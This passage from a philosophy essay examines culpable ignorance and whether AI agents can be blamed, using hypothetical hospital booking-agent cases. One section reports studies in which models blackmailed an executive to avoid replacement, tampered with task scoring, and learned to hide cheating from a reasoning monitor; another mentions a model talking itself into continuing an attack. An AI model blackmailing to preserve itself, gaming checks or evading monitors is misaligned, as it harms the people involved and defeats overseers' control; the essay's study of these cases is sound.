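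Peels's other objection is that akrasia is common where it matters most. Students often neglect to prepare for an exam when they know they should, and policemen often fail to gather all the evidence. Peels thinks they give in easily because they don't foresee what they will end up ignorant of or what they will do as a result. I find the observation convincing, but a volitionist can use his explanation to argue against him. Zimmerman requires a person to foresee the kind of thing her act will lead to. If the policeman had no idea what his laziness would cause, he is to blame for being lazy, but perhaps not for the wrongful arrest that followed.

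Volitionists disagree about whether these results are a discovery or a warning about what we can know. Peels replies that we should suspect any philosophical argument that would overturn a practice as important as blame, and accept it only if every premise is at least as convincing as the belief that people are often to blame. In the related debate in criminal law, Douglas Husak argues that ignorance of the law always reduces culpability, because only akratic offenders are fully culpable. Gideon Yaffe answers, in *Is Akrasia Necessary for Culpability?* (2018), that this is hard to reconcile with Husak's own view that culpability depends on how a person responds to reasons.

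### Weaker kinds of awareness

Most philosophers who want to resist the argument while keeping its starting point, that blame requires awareness, say that volitionists demand too much awareness.

One proposal is that wrongdoers need not be conscious of their belief that what they are doing is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example from Ishtiyaque Haji, in which Susan's libertarian friends say that nobody has to pay taxes. She doesn't find their arguments very convincing, but she wants to fit in, so she talks herself into consciously judging that she shouldn't pay. It seems fair to blame her for not paying, because underneath she still believes that it is wrong.

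Zimmerman answers that people cannot intend to follow or defy a belief they are not thinking about. Such a belief therefore plays no part in the reasons for which they act, and they can't be to blame because of it. Peels replies with the example of a lecture in which he tells a class that Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. He says this because he believes that there are students in the room, that they ought to know it, and that telling people things informs them, but he isn't thinking about any of these beliefs. Zimmerman makes an exception for routine acts, but Peels may never have said that sentence before, and if saying it counts as routine, then so do a great many of the things we do.

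Peels is right that dormant beliefs can be among a person's reasons *for* acting, as the lecture example shows, but this helps him less than he thinks. Someone who knows that her act is wrong acts *despite* that belief, which she can do only if the belief has some influence on her. Susan's belief does, since it is why she needs to talk herself into acting. But in the case of the forgetful babysitter, which Peels also uses, the belief about the allergy has no influence, so she doesn't act despite it. Levy (2018), who by then no longer required conscious belief, still doubted that dormant beliefs could support responsibility in the way Peels wanted.

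Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless offer a better explanation of how the babysitter can be blamed. If she turned on a film knowing that it might make her forget, her awareness of that risk can be enough to blame her for forgetting, even if she never judged that she ought to leave the film off.

In *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007), Alexander Guerrero also appeals to risk to attack premise 2, which he calls the Ignorance Thesis. Suppose someone doesn't know whether an animal has significant moral status, and knows that she doesn't know. On his principle she is blameworthy for killing it or having it killed, unless she believes that something of substantial moral importance compels her to. Her uncertainty may be innocent, since the question is hard, but she is to blame for going ahead in spite of it. Husak generalises the idea, holding that a person can be directly to blame for an act she believes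 *may* be wrong.

A volitionist will ask what this person believes about taking such risks. If she thinks she shouldn't take them, she is akratic, and volitionism already covers her. If she thinks the risk is acceptable, she is ignorant of Guerrero's principle, and the regress can begin again. I doubt this is a complete answer, because it assumes that she has to accept a principle against recklessness before she can be reckless. We ordinarily call a driver reckless for overtaking on a blind bend without asking what he believes about overtaking.

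Robichaud proposes the weakest of these requirements in *On Culpable Ignorance and Akrasia*. Few drivers think they are obliged to check their brake lights before each journey, but many think it would be a good idea. Suppose one of them doesn't check, the lights fail, and somebody dies in the resulting accident. Robichaud thinks the driver can be to blame. The driver saw enough reason to make checking a rational choice, even though he didn't think the reasons decisive, so we could reasonably have expected him to check.

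Levy denies this. If the driver thinks he has enough reason to check and enough reason not to, then something trivial, such as whether it is raining, will settle what he does, and we can't expect someone to do what depends on chance. In *Culpable ignorance* (2016) he holds that we can reasonably expect people to take an opportunity to improve what they know only when they would be akratic not to take it. One reply, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that many defenders of free will regard a choice between evenly matched reasons as the clearest case of control, not as a matter of chance. Robichaud would then have to defend that kind of free will, which is controversial. A simpler reply is that people choose between acceptable options all day, and if trivial factors settled all those choices, Levy's argument would imply that we couldn't reasonably expect anyone to do anything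 she didn't think she must.

### Following the chain in cases A and B

On the volitionist view, a machine is blameworthy only if it judges that what it is about to do is wrong, all things considered, and does it, or if its present ignorance goes back to an occasion when it did. The weaker views ask for less, and they give different verdicts on the booking agent:

| What blame requires | Case A: a false discharge record | Case B: little weight for the patient |
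|---|---|---|
| A belief, in mind at the time, that the act is wrong | Not to blame | Not to blame |
| The same belief, possibly dormant | To blame only if it had already learned that the man was still in treatment | To blame only if it holds some principle that condemns the cancellation |
| Awareness that the act may be wrong | To blame if it recognised that the record might be mistaken | To blame if it was unsure whether patients like him deserved more weight |
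| Awareness of good enough reason to act otherwise | To blame if it thought ringing the ward a good idea and didn't ring | Not to blame, if the little weight it gives him never adds up to good enough reason |

The agent in case B, as described, is cleared of blame in every row, since it has no doubts and is not ignoring any principle. This holds only if Rosen's Parity Thesis is true, which says that ignorance of right and wrong excuses just as ignorance of fact does.

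In case A, the regress goes from the cancellation to the agent's false belief that the patient has gone home, and then to the cause of that belief. If a ward clerk ticked the wrong box, the cause was someone else's mistake. If the agent was instead relying on its own note that discharge records never need checking, Aristotle would probably have blamed it. A volitionist would blame it only if it wrote the note while judging that it ought not to. If it thought the note was a harmless way to save time, it was also ignorant when it wrote the note.

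The chain will often lead to developers, who may have given the agent no way to ring the ward, or rewarded it so heavily for cutting wasted journeys that it stopped looking for signs of error. Those are benighting acts, but the agent didn't perform them. Premise 3 makes a person answerable for ignorance that comes from *her own* blameworthy act, not someone else's. Rosen's case of Gus is similar to that of the man with the spiked drink. Gus hits an old lady on the subway while on a drug that destroys self-control. If somebody drugged him against his will, he may well not be to blame.

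Case B resembles the rest of Rosen's story about Bonnie. Shortly before the taxi incident, a virus changed what she counts as a reason. Her ability to reason is intact, her selfish outlook is surprisingly hard to argue against, and she has thought it through as carefully as anyone could ask. Rosen concludes that she is not to blame. The booking agent's training did to it roughly what the virus did to Bonnie, except that the agent had no better outlook before.

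The blame passes to the developers only if they satisfy the same requirement. Suppose an engineer knows that the old records undervalue some patients and judges that it would be wrong to train the agent on them without a correction, but does it anyway to meet a deadline. She is akratic, and if she foresaw that patients like this one would miss treatment, she is to blame for it. A benighting act usually makes the person who commits it ignorant, but this engineer has made the agent ignorant and then put it to use.

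But more likely she never examined the records, or assumed that a colleague had. Then she was ignorant, and we have to look for an earlier knowing wrong, both by her and by the colleague. Zimmerman begins his book with a tragedy to which many people unwittingly contributed, and asks whether their ignorance absolves them all. For a software system with dozens of contributors, his answer will often be that nobody is to blame. Some writers on AI worry about harms for which no one is responsible, and they usually attribute this to the machine. On the volitionist view the machine makes little difference, because a hospital that used human clerks and paper lists would usually be in the same position.

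This view gives developers an incentive to ask few questions, since people who do so seldom act against their own better judgment. An organisation can change that by telling its staff plainly that they must test the data. An engineer who reads the rule in the morning and skips the test that day can't easily claim that testing didn't occur to her.

### Models that call an act wrong and do it

Volitionism also makes machine blame partly an empirical question, because researchers can look for models that judge an act to be wrong and do it anyway. Some results from 2025 look at first like clear examples.

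In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into fictional companies where they could read and send email on their own. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to have the model replaced. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Before doing so, models often wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical. Telling them not to do such things reduced the rate, but not to zero.

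In their reasoning, the models typically went on to conclude that blackmail was nevertheless the best available move, given the threat and the shortage of time, so this was usually not akrasia. They resemble Bonnie, who also knew that she was in the wrong but thought that something else mattered more. Volitionists would disagree about whether to excuse them, even though this case looks the most damning. Rosen would excuse them because they were ignorant of how much the moral reasons weighed, whereas a volitionist who requires only the belief that an act is *morally* wrong, not that it is wrong on balance, would not.

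Whether the models took the scenario to be real also matters. When Anthropic asked Opus 4 to consider this before acting, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the models blackmailed people only because they thought nobody would be hurt. Later models behave better in such scenarios, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the J-space study until the researchers interfered with its internal activity.

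METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 tampered with its scoring, or found some similar way to get a high mark without doing the work, in about 30% of runs on one set of AI research tasks and in under 1% of runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR asked the model ten times whether one of these solutions respected what the user had wanted, and it answered no each time. This shows that o3 could tell that the solution was not what the user wanted, but not that it had this thought while it was cheating, which is all that matters to a volitionist. Judging that the user wouldn't want something is also different from judging that one ought not to do it, although the two are close for a software assistant.

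One of the three hacking incidents resembles what Rosen calls ordinary weakness of will, because Claude Mythos 5 argued itself out of the idea that its attack might be real. It lost confidence in a fact about its situation, whereas Rosen's weak-willed person loses confidence in a moral judgment, but in both cases the agent no longer believes that the act is wrong when acting. Volitionism therefore implies that the model was not blameworthy unless it knew that it was reasoning badly. A human contestant who behaved like that would get little sympathy, and I take this as a reason to doubt volitionism more than as a reason to excuse the model.

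These findings depend heavily on what models write, and written reasoning is doubtful evidence both that a model knew it was doing wrong and that it didn't. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on, and used a second model to monitor it. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the model's actions. This is strong support for using written reasoning as evidence. But when the researchers penalised the model during training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about it. An agent's training may therefore be the reason it never writes "this is wrong".

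The opposite error is also possible, because a model may write "this is unethical" only because such remarks are common in the text it learned from, while the remark has no influence on what it does next. Zimmerman requires that the belief play a role in the agent's reasons, if only as something the agent acts in spite of, and researchers could test for that. Suppose that a model writes that an act is wrong and then does it in 40 of 100 runs. Researchers remove the internal patterns connected with wrongness, as Anthropic did with those for honesty, and run it again. If it now does the act in 70 runs, the judgment had been holding it back, and there is some case for saying that in the original 40 it acted in spite of that judgment. If the figure stays at 40, the judgment it wrote had no influence on whether it did the act.

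This would still not distinguish akrasia from Bonnie's state. To do that, the researchers would have to stop the model just before it acts, preferably in many copies of the same run, ask it what it ought to do all things considered, and then let it continue without the question in its record. Akrasia requires the judgment and the act to occur together, so it isn't enough to compare a model's answers on an ethics questionnaire with its conduct in a later task. A model that condemns lying in one conversation and lies in another may be inconsistent, or may not see the second case as lying.

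## Blame for ignorance that comes from vice or from unused ability

According to volitionism, a person who has never acted against her own judgment is not to blame, however carelessly she formed that judgment. Some philosophers reply that ignorance can be a person's fault even if she never knew better. They disagree about whether the fault must lie in her character or can lie in her failure to use an ability she had.

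### Mr. Potter

FitzPatrick takes his main example from Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life* (1946). Mr. Potter, a powerful businessman, ruins poor families in Bedford Falls and regards his methods as "permissibly aggressive". He knows what he is doing to them but gives it far too little weight. He learned his outlook from an equally ruthless father, who taught him that searching reflection was for sissies. He may never have neglected to examine his views while knowing that he ought to.

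FitzPatrick agrees with volitionists that Potter is to blame for his business practices only if he is to blame for his ignorance. But he thinks that this depends on what we could reasonably have expected Potter to do about it. Potter had a good education, and for years he lived in the same town as Peter and George Bailey, who saw things very differently. He could have understood their objections, but he dismissed them as "socialist" out of complacency and arrogance. (If he avoided them because he sensed that they would disturb him, this would be what Thomas Aquinas called affected ignorance. Someone in that state usually knows that he is keeping himself in the dark, so volitionists can blame him too.)

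On FitzPatrick's definition, ignorance is culpable if we could reasonably have expected the person to avoid or correct it, given his abilities and social opportunities, and he failed to do so because of akrasia or the culpable exercise of vices such as overconfidence, dogmatism or incuriosity. The word "culpable" seems to restart the regress, since we can ask what makes the exercise of a vice culpable. FitzPatrick answers that it is enough if we could reasonably have expected the person to know better. He still keeps a weak knowledge condition, that Potter must know in general that beliefs need critical scrutiny. Potter knows this from business, where he would never rely on a single firm with a stake in the answer for his interest rate forecasts, but he doesn't apply it to his moral beliefs.

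Levy objects that Potter could not have reasoned his way to a better outlook, because Potter thinks the Baileys' arguments are foolish. He doesn't see his vices as vices, so he has no reason of his own to correct them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, FitzPatrick replied in 2017 that if we can't expect Potter to resist his vices now, he is to blame for the earlier choices that formed them. As the encyclopedia points out, a volitionist will ask whether Potter saw those choices as wrong.

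FitzPatrick's weak knowledge condition provides a better reply. Potter already accepts that he shouldn't trust the unopposed opinions of interested parties, and his rich friends' opinions are of that kind. He could therefore reach the right conclusion by reasoning from something he believes, which is what Levy asks for. This reply doesn't work for someone who has never learned that beliefs need scrutiny, and FitzPatrick concedes that with such a person we might have to look further into the past.

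James Montmarquet goes further. He holds that we expect people to be open to considerations of truth and value whether or not they see any need to be, so a person can be to blame for not being open to that need. He applies this to Zimmerman's case of Perry, who paralyses Doris by dragging her from a wrecked car that he thinks is about to explode. It never occurred to Perry that he might do more harm than good. Montmarquet blames him for taking too little care in forming his belief, which is harsh because Perry thought he had only moments to act.

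Montmarquet also thinks that people directly control their beliefs by controlling the care with which they form them. He compares this to careful whistling, where the whistler controls both the care and the whistling. Zimmerman answers that whistling is an action, while a belief is a state that results from actions. Zimmerman seems right, but Montmarquet could give up the claim that people directly control their beliefs and still blame Perry for the lack of care.

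### A vice or a pattern of errors

We might call a language model dogmatic if it sticks to its first answer whatever the evidence. Potter's case suggests two ways to tell whether it really is. His dismissals protect a view that suits him, and he applies a higher standard where his own money is at stake. A model that was merely weak at some kind of task would show neither feature.

Developers could test the booking agent for both by giving it pairs of records that contain the same obvious mistake, where believing one record means cancelling a ride and believing the other means keeping it. If the agent misses the mistake equally often in both, it is just bad at spotting such mistakes. If it misses the mistake mostly when believing the record lets it cancel, and its training rewarded it for cancelling, then it is careless where that serves its aims, as Potter is. Claude Mythos 5 may have done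 something similar when it accepted a weak argument about a date that let it continue its attack. But a single run can't establish a trait, and a model trained mostly on older text might find a date in 2026 suspicious whatever it stood to gain.

FitzPatrick might not count even a self-serving pattern as a blameworthy vice in the agent. He holds Potter responsible for traits that began in childhood because, following Aristotle, he thinks adults keep shaping their characters through their choices. Most models can't do this, because their parameters stay fixed after release and nothing they do in one session changes the dispositions they bring to the next. They are like Potter as a boy, who had his father's outlook and no chance yet to revise it. An agent that writes notes for its later sessions is more like the adult Potter if the notes make it more careless over time.

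Montmarquet's version suits machines better, because it requires only a lack of care on one occasion and no history of forming a character. Much of an agent's care consists of actions, such as opening another file or messaging the ward, and it can do more or less of this for each patient. But Montmarquet's openness is something we expect of *persons*. His account explains what a machine would be to blame for if we could expect openness of it, but not whether we can.

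### Hot Dog

Some lapses seem blameworthy even though they reveal no bad trait. In George Sher's case "Hot Dog", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Alessandra drives to school on a hot day to collect her children, with the family's dog, Sheba, in the back of the van. She leaves Sheba there because the pickup never takes long. This time, misbehaviour, unwise punishment and bungled administration at the school take hours to sort out, and when she returns, Sheba is unconscious from the heat.

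Alessandra isn't callous, and she had no reason to set an alarm. Yet many people think she is to blame. Sher, Randolph Clarke and others explain this by saying that she should have remembered the dog and could have done so. This view is *capacitarianism*. (Some philosophers instead take forgetting as a sign that a person didn't care enough, which is hard to believe of Alessandra.)

A case of Rosen's shows how capacitarianism differs from the character account. A surgeon orders type B blood for a patient with type A because she didn't double-check his chart. FitzPatrick thinks she has probably done nothing culpable if the thought of checking slipped her mind for the first time and doctors can normally rely on their memory for such things. He would judge her differently if she knew she was forgetful and had arranged no backup. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy (Fernando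 Rudy-Hiller, who later wrote with Sebastián about machines) blames the surgeon even for a single lapse, though less than if she had acted knowingly. He objects that FitzPatrick's definition attributes every culpable failure of awareness to a defect of character, when a surgeon of excellent character can still be at fault.

Rudy holds that a person controls something if she has the abilities needed to bring it about and a fair opportunity to use them, even if she doesn't use them. She needs two kinds of ability, one for becoming aware of things, such as noticing and remembering, and one for recognising moral considerations and acting on them. He presumes that seemingly normal adults have both kinds, and a fair opportunity to use them, until evidence shows otherwise. For example, the surgeon might turn out to have a damaged memory or a long record of forgetting charts, or to have been exhausted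 in her third consecutive twelve-hour shift.

The main objection is that noticing and remembering are not under a person's control. The surgeon can decide to look at the chart, but she can't decide to remember that it needs looking at. Levy concludes that to expect her to remember is to expect a lucky glitch. Capacitarians have answered in several ways:

- Sher gives up the requirement of control. He holds that Alessandra is responsible because her forgetting came from what makes her the person she is, including her concern for her children. Angela Smith objects that such a causal link isn't enough to justify blame.
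- Clarke keeps the requirement for acts and omissions, but says that a failure to remember need only fall below a standard. It can be faulty without being something the person is to blame for.
- Rudy denies that we control only what we do intentionally. If someone has usually remembered in the past and nothing now prevents her, he thinks it reasonable to expect her to remember.

Rudy-Hiller's reply works only if the present circumstances resemble the past ones, and he revised his view in 2019 for this reason. He now requires that the person be aware of the risk that something will slip her mind and know how to prevent it. Alessandra had never faced such an afternoon at the school, so she may well be innocent on the revised view. The revision is a large concession, because capacitarianism's appeal was that it explained blame without requiring any awareness.

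### What a model could have noticed

Suppose the record in case A contained a visible sign of the error, a discharge date two days before the patient's admission. After he misses dialysis, a nurse asks the agent whether anything is wrong with the record, and it points out the dates at once. This shows that the agent can recognise the mistake when a question directs its attention to the record, just as Alessandra would have remembered Sheba if someone had asked where the dog was. A capacitarian needs to know whether the agent could have noticed the dates without being asked.

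*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) proposes, as a first approximation, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This fits translation or arithmetic well but remembering badly, since Alessandra could hardly try to remember the dog without already having it in mind.

A better test is to rerun the agent from the same starting point, without prompting, and count how often it notices. Sher says that someone could have noticed if she would have noticed in an appropriate range of alternative situations. We have to imagine those situations for people, but developers can run them for an agent. One success in a thousand runs would not be enough to show that it could have noticed. Levy makes the same point about Alessandra. If one imagined situation in which she remembers the dog were enough, we would blame people who are plainly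 blameless. To exclude lucky guesses, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates tasks that a model has practically no chance of solving from those it solves with at least some chosen probability. Some tasks fall between the two because the model solves them sometimes but not reliably. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) adds that success must survive small changes in the wording. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a single failure proves little, because a model may fail by chance or because the question is ambiguous.

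The reruns must also include false records. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) measures a model's performance on a task on its own, with correct results from the earlier steps, and with corrupted ones. An agent could handle thousands of correct records perfectly and still be very bad at catching false ones, so its good performance in ordinary use wouldn't show that it could have caught this one. That performance may also come from an earlier version of the model. This is an extreme form of Sher's objection that people can lose an ability they once had.

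It is still hard to say which situations are similar enough. Suppose the agent notices impossible dates in 95% of runs with five bookings and 3% of runs with four hundred. Rudy's distinction between ability and opportunity helps. The first figure shows that the agent has the ability, and the second suggests that a long list deprives it of a fair opportunity, just as a third long shift deprives the surgeon of one. If the agent had four hundred bookings that day, it has an excuse that the people who gave it the list may not have.

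Levy's objection about luck applies almost literally to a language model, because identical reruns can differ only through the random sampling of words (and perhaps small variations in the computation). If the agent notices the dates in 40% of reruns, whether it noticed them for this patient was a matter of chance. If it notices them in 98%, the failure looks like bad luck, and it seems fair to say that we expected better. But a high success rate justifies this only in the sense that we expect a lift to come, and nobody blames a lift for getting stuck. Blame requires the kind of expectation we have of surgeons, whom we hold to a standard.

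Rudy can explain the difference, because he also requires the ability to recognise and respond to moral considerations, which a lift lacks. But he presumes this ability only in seemingly normal adults, so anyone who wants to blame a booking agent has to produce evidence that it has the ability.

### The visible sign in case A

If the agent has these moral abilities, the philosophers disagree about whether it is to blame for missing the dates. FitzPatrick would excuse an agent that normally checks dates and slipped once. He would blame it only if it missed them through something like arrogance or laziness that it was responsible for, and he would ask whether it applied a higher standard elsewhere, for example by rejecting invoices with impossible dates. Montmarquet would blame it if it took too little care over this one record, even if it saw no need for more care.

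Rudy's original account is the strictest about single lapses. The agent is to blame if it reliably notices such dates and nothing interfered, however good its character. His revised view also requires that the agent was aware it might overlook something and knew how to guard against that, perhaps because its instructions warned that discharge records often contain mistakes. Sher would add that the lapse must come from the features that make the agent what it is. Almost any lapse by a model could be said to meet this condition, because the model's parameters produce everything it does.

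The same accounts also make it easier to blame the developers. A volitionist excuses an engineer if it never occurred to her that the discharge records might be unreliable. FitzPatrick could blame her if she was too incurious to look at them, especially if she would never have trusted unchecked data about her own pay. A capacitarian would only need to show that she should have realized the records might be unreliable and, with her training and the time she had, could have.

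## Blame for what an action shows about the agent

In the ancient world, a slaveholder could beat her slave without ever having asked whether slavery was wrong. Volitionists will not blame her unless she knowingly did wrong at some point, and capacitarians ask whether she could have realized that slavery was wrong. Other philosophers blame her regardless, since she knew she was hurting him and did it because his pain mattered little to her.

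Theories that base blame on what an action shows about the agent start from P. F. Strawson's idea that resentment responds to the regard or disregard people show us, which philosophers now call an agent's *quality of will*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the basic idea is that an agent is blameworthy for an act that conflicts with morality if it arises from a lack of proper regard for others' morally significant interests, and praiseworthy for an act that accords with morality if it arises from proper regard for them. Neither judgment depends on the agent's beliefs about right and wrong.

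### What the agent has to know

T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert have turned this idea into a general theory of responsibility, which Levy, a critic, was the first to call attributionism. On this theory, a person is responsible for an act, an omission or a belief if it reflects how she evaluates things. She is responsible even if a harsh upbringing gave her the attitude, she had no control over it, or nobody could have expected her to see that what she did was wrong.

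Talbert asks what a wrongdoer has to know for her act to express the attitudes that make blame appropriate. Usually she has to know the facts. A host who puts arsenic in her guests' tea, believing it is sugar, may care about them a great deal. Her ignorance excuses her because it explains what she did without our having to suppose that she was indifferent to them.

Believing that an act is permissible doesn't excuse anyone in this way. Ayn, the employer, knows what her demands do to her workers, so making those demands shows how little the workers matter to her, even if she thinks she is entitled to them. Rosen excused Bonnie, who took a family's taxi after a virus had changed her values, because she no longer knew how much other people's interests matter. An attributionist would blame her for giving those interests so little weight.

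Attributionists and their allies disagree about whether the agent must also be aware of the features that make her act wrong. Talbert and Elizabeth Harman think she must, but Nomy Arpaly doesn't, mainly because of Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps a slave escape without being able to say why. Suppose a manager knows that he has rejected an applicant who needs the job, but doesn't realise that he did so because of her accent. Arpaly can blame him for the prejudice, whereas Talbert's requirement seems to excuse him, since he is unaware of what made the rejection wrong.

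### The forgotten birthday

Smith goes further than most attributionists and holds that an agent can sometimes be to blame even when she is ignorant of the facts. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday doesn't know she is neglecting him, but she is open to blame if she forgot because she cares less about him than a friend should.

This is plausible because what people notice and remember depends partly on what matters to them. But it also depends on much else, and Alessandra was fond of the dog she forgot. Levy and Talbert both suspect that people misjudge such cases by inferring from a bad outcome that the person didn't care. Murray and colleagues (2019), whose findings the encyclopedia reports, offer evidence against this suspicion. In their studies, whether people held a forgetful person responsible depended mainly on whether she had had a fair chance to remember, and less on how much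 she cared. The result favors capacitarians. It doesn't refute Smith, but she can't assume that we blame forgetful friends for the reason she gives.

A single lapse is therefore weak evidence of what someone cares about, and a pattern is much stronger evidence. A man who forgets everybody's birthday is absent-minded, but one who remembers his boss's every year and always forgets his sister's gives her reason to think he cares less about her. If the booking agent misses impossible discharge dates in everyone's records, its mistake about the dialysis patient shows nothing about its regard for him. If it catches them for private patients and misses them for patients like him, it has given him less attention. The apparent factual ignorance in case A would then have the same source as the cancellation in case B.

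### Whether such blame is fair

Rosen and Levy both think it is unfair to blame someone who blamelessly believes there is no compelling moral reason against what she is doing. FitzPatrick adds that blameworthy people deserve adverse treatment, and that people deserve such treatment only if it was reasonable to expect better of them.

Talbert grants that a wrongdoer who is ignorant through no fault of her own may have been unable to reason her way to the right act, but he denies that this protects her from blame. If she harmed you knowingly and deliberately, her act may express the judgment that your interests don't matter and that she can overlook your objections. You are entitled to reject that judgment, whatever produced it. Talbert and Smith both understand blame as a kind of moral protest, and a victim can protest without first looking into the wrongdoer's childhood.

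Which of them is right depends on what blaming someone involves. Susan Wolf argued in 1990 that acting from one's own values is not enough for real responsibility, because those values might be the product of a traumatic childhood that left the person unable to tell good values from bad. Gary Watson replied in 1996 that responsibility has two "faces." Conduct is *attributable* to a person when it discloses her basic values, and this is enough for us to call her cruel or cowardly. Holding her *accountable* means making demands on her and treating her worse if she doesn't meet them. Accountability raises questions of fairness that attributability doesn't. A man from a brutal home may really be cruel, even if it would be unfair to make him suffer for it as we might another man.

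Most of the dispute looks easier to resolve in these terms. Talbert's victim can correctly call the wrongdoer contemptuous even if Rosen is right that sanctions would be unfair. But attributionists reject this compromise, because they hold that anyone whose conduct is attributable to her is also accountable for it. Their critics answer that blame, as attributionists describe it, is then hardly more than a bad opinion of someone. Rosen has argued that resentment includes the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer. If he is right, Talbert's defence of protest does not justify resentment, because a person can protest without wanting anyone to suffer.

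### The taxi that runs a man over

The conditions for attributability are weaker than those for accountability, so a machine has the best chance of meeting the conditions for attributability. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some systems that exist now, or probably will soon, meet them. By blame they mean judging an agent morally bad in some respect and disapproving of what it did, without anger, resentment or punishment.

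The argument begins with Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. He has learned that it is profitable to follow the traffic rules, except when nobody is watching. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. There is no room to drive round him, and stopping or turning back would take time. It is dark and the passengers are deep in conversation, so Travis drives over the man. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal, has learned the same lesson. It registers the same facts and also drives over the man.

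If Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to the man, it seems that Tesber must be as well. The natural reply is that a car is "indifferent" only in a manner of speaking. Altehenger and colleagues answer by defining indifference in terms of desire, as Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder did in their 2014 book *In Praise of Desire*. To care about something is to desire it intrinsically, that is, for itself and not as a means to something else. An agent is then blameworthy for an act if either of two things explains it:

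- the agent intrinsically desires something that is wrong or bad;
- the agent lacks an intrinsic desire for something that is right or good.

David Shoemaker explains caring through emotions, while Scanlon and Talbert base quality of will on judgments about reasons. Altehenger and colleagues avoid both accounts because they don't want to claim that machines have emotions or make such judgments. So their conclusion doesn't follow from attributionism as Scanlon, Smith and Talbert defend it.

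To show that Tesber can have desires at all, they go through the main theories of what a desire is.

| Theory | What it is to desire something | Does Tesber desire profit? |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalist | Being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about | Yes |
| Teleofunctionalist | Having an inner state whose function is to cause such acts; evolution, learning or design can supply the function | Yes |
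| Reward theory | Having a learning system in which representing the thing makes a positive learning signal more likely | Yes, if it learns by reinforcement |
| Phenomenological | Being disposed to feel pleasure on coming to believe that it has happened | Nobody knows, because nobody knows which physical systems can have feelings |

Arpaly and Schroeder accept the reward theory. On this theory, Louis wants people to smile at him if his brain is built so that a smile tends to set off a learning signal. When Ella smiles at a dance step he has just taken, the signal strengthens the connection that produced the step, making him more likely to take it again. Reinforcement learning in machines works in much the same way.

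A functionalist might object that Tesber has no beliefs, and so no desires, because its inner states play no part in producing speech. Altehenger and colleagues reply that, by this reasoning, most animals and all infants would have no desires either. The reply is convincing, but they must then find some other difference between Tesber and a rattlesnake.

They look for it in the last step, which is to show that what Tesber lacks explains what it did. Not every absence explains something. We say that crops failed because the rains didn't come, but not because aliens didn't bring eternal life to every creature on Earth, even though that would also have saved the crops. Following Arpaly and Schroeder, they require that the missing thing be present, and make a difference, in some nearby possible world, meaning a way things could easily have been. An engineer could easily have given Tesber a desire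 to avoid killing people, or Tesber could have learned one in other surroundings, and it would then have stopped. But biology prevents a dog or a toddler from acquiring such a sophisticated desire, so its absence doesn't explain their bad behaviour, and they are not blameworthy.

By the same reasoning, a care robot that acted from an intrinsic desire to relieve suffering would show good will, and a combat drone whose only desire in combat was to kill people would show ill will.

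### Ill will or no will at all

The most serious worry about Tesber is that it has no attitude toward the man at all. Levy and Shoemaker have raised the same doubt about people with severely impaired moral understanding. They argue that such a person may fail to respect others, but that disrespect requires a grasp of the norms she is violating. Michael McKenna holds that an agent whose impairment is bad enough can't act from a will with any moral quality. Talbert rejects this, and by 2011 Watson held that an impaired person can do the kind of wrong that matters for blame without being accountable for it.

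A more basic difference between Tesber and an impaired human like Travis is that Travis knows what it is to run somebody over, since he can be hurt himself and has lived among people who can. In the story, Tesber "detects a man", but that could mean only that it sorts the thing in the road into a category labelled "man" and works out how much each manoeuvre would delay it. If it doesn't represent that the man will be injured, it is ignorant of what it is doing, and even attributionists would usually excuse it. We need to know more about what Tesber is aware of before we ask about its will.

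If Tesber does represent the man's death, whether its indifference counts depends on the requirement about nearby worlds. That requirement gives odd results. Suppose a robot lawnmower has learned by reinforcement to cut grass quickly, and represents hedgehogs in its path but gives them no weight. If its engineers could have added a penalty for hitting hedgehogs with an afternoon's work, then its lack of a desire to avoid them explains the next hedgehog's death, and the mower is blameworthy. But a man who was born without any capacity for concern, and whom no small change would have made kinder, would not be blameworthy for his cruelty on this ground. How easily somebody else could change an agent seems to have little to do with the agent's will. The result also fits badly with the work that Altehenger and colleagues cite to show that psychopaths can be blameworthy in the attributability sense.

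They can fall back on accepting that some animals and small children are blameworthy in this weak sense and saying that this isn't so bad. But the less it takes to be blameworthy, the closer blaming Tesber comes to calling a dog vicious, which is more a warning to other people than a judgment on the dog.

A more promising way to tell ill will from the absence of will is to ask whether the system gives weight to anybody's interests. Tesber gives weight to nobody's, so it is like a man who sees no colours at all and therefore doesn't dislike red. The booking agent in case B gives most patients' health a good deal of weight and this patient's less, which is the kind of comparison that regard for people involves. The objection from absence of will is therefore stronger against Tesber than against the booking agent.

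That holds only if the agent is weighing patients' health. It may instead have learned to protect the fees the hospital loses when well-insured patients miss appointments, in which case it would have no more regard for the other patients than for this one. Developers could test this by varying harm and lost fees separately, so that a missed ride sometimes costs the hospital money without harming the patient and sometimes harms him greatly without costing the hospital anything.

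### Whose attitude it is

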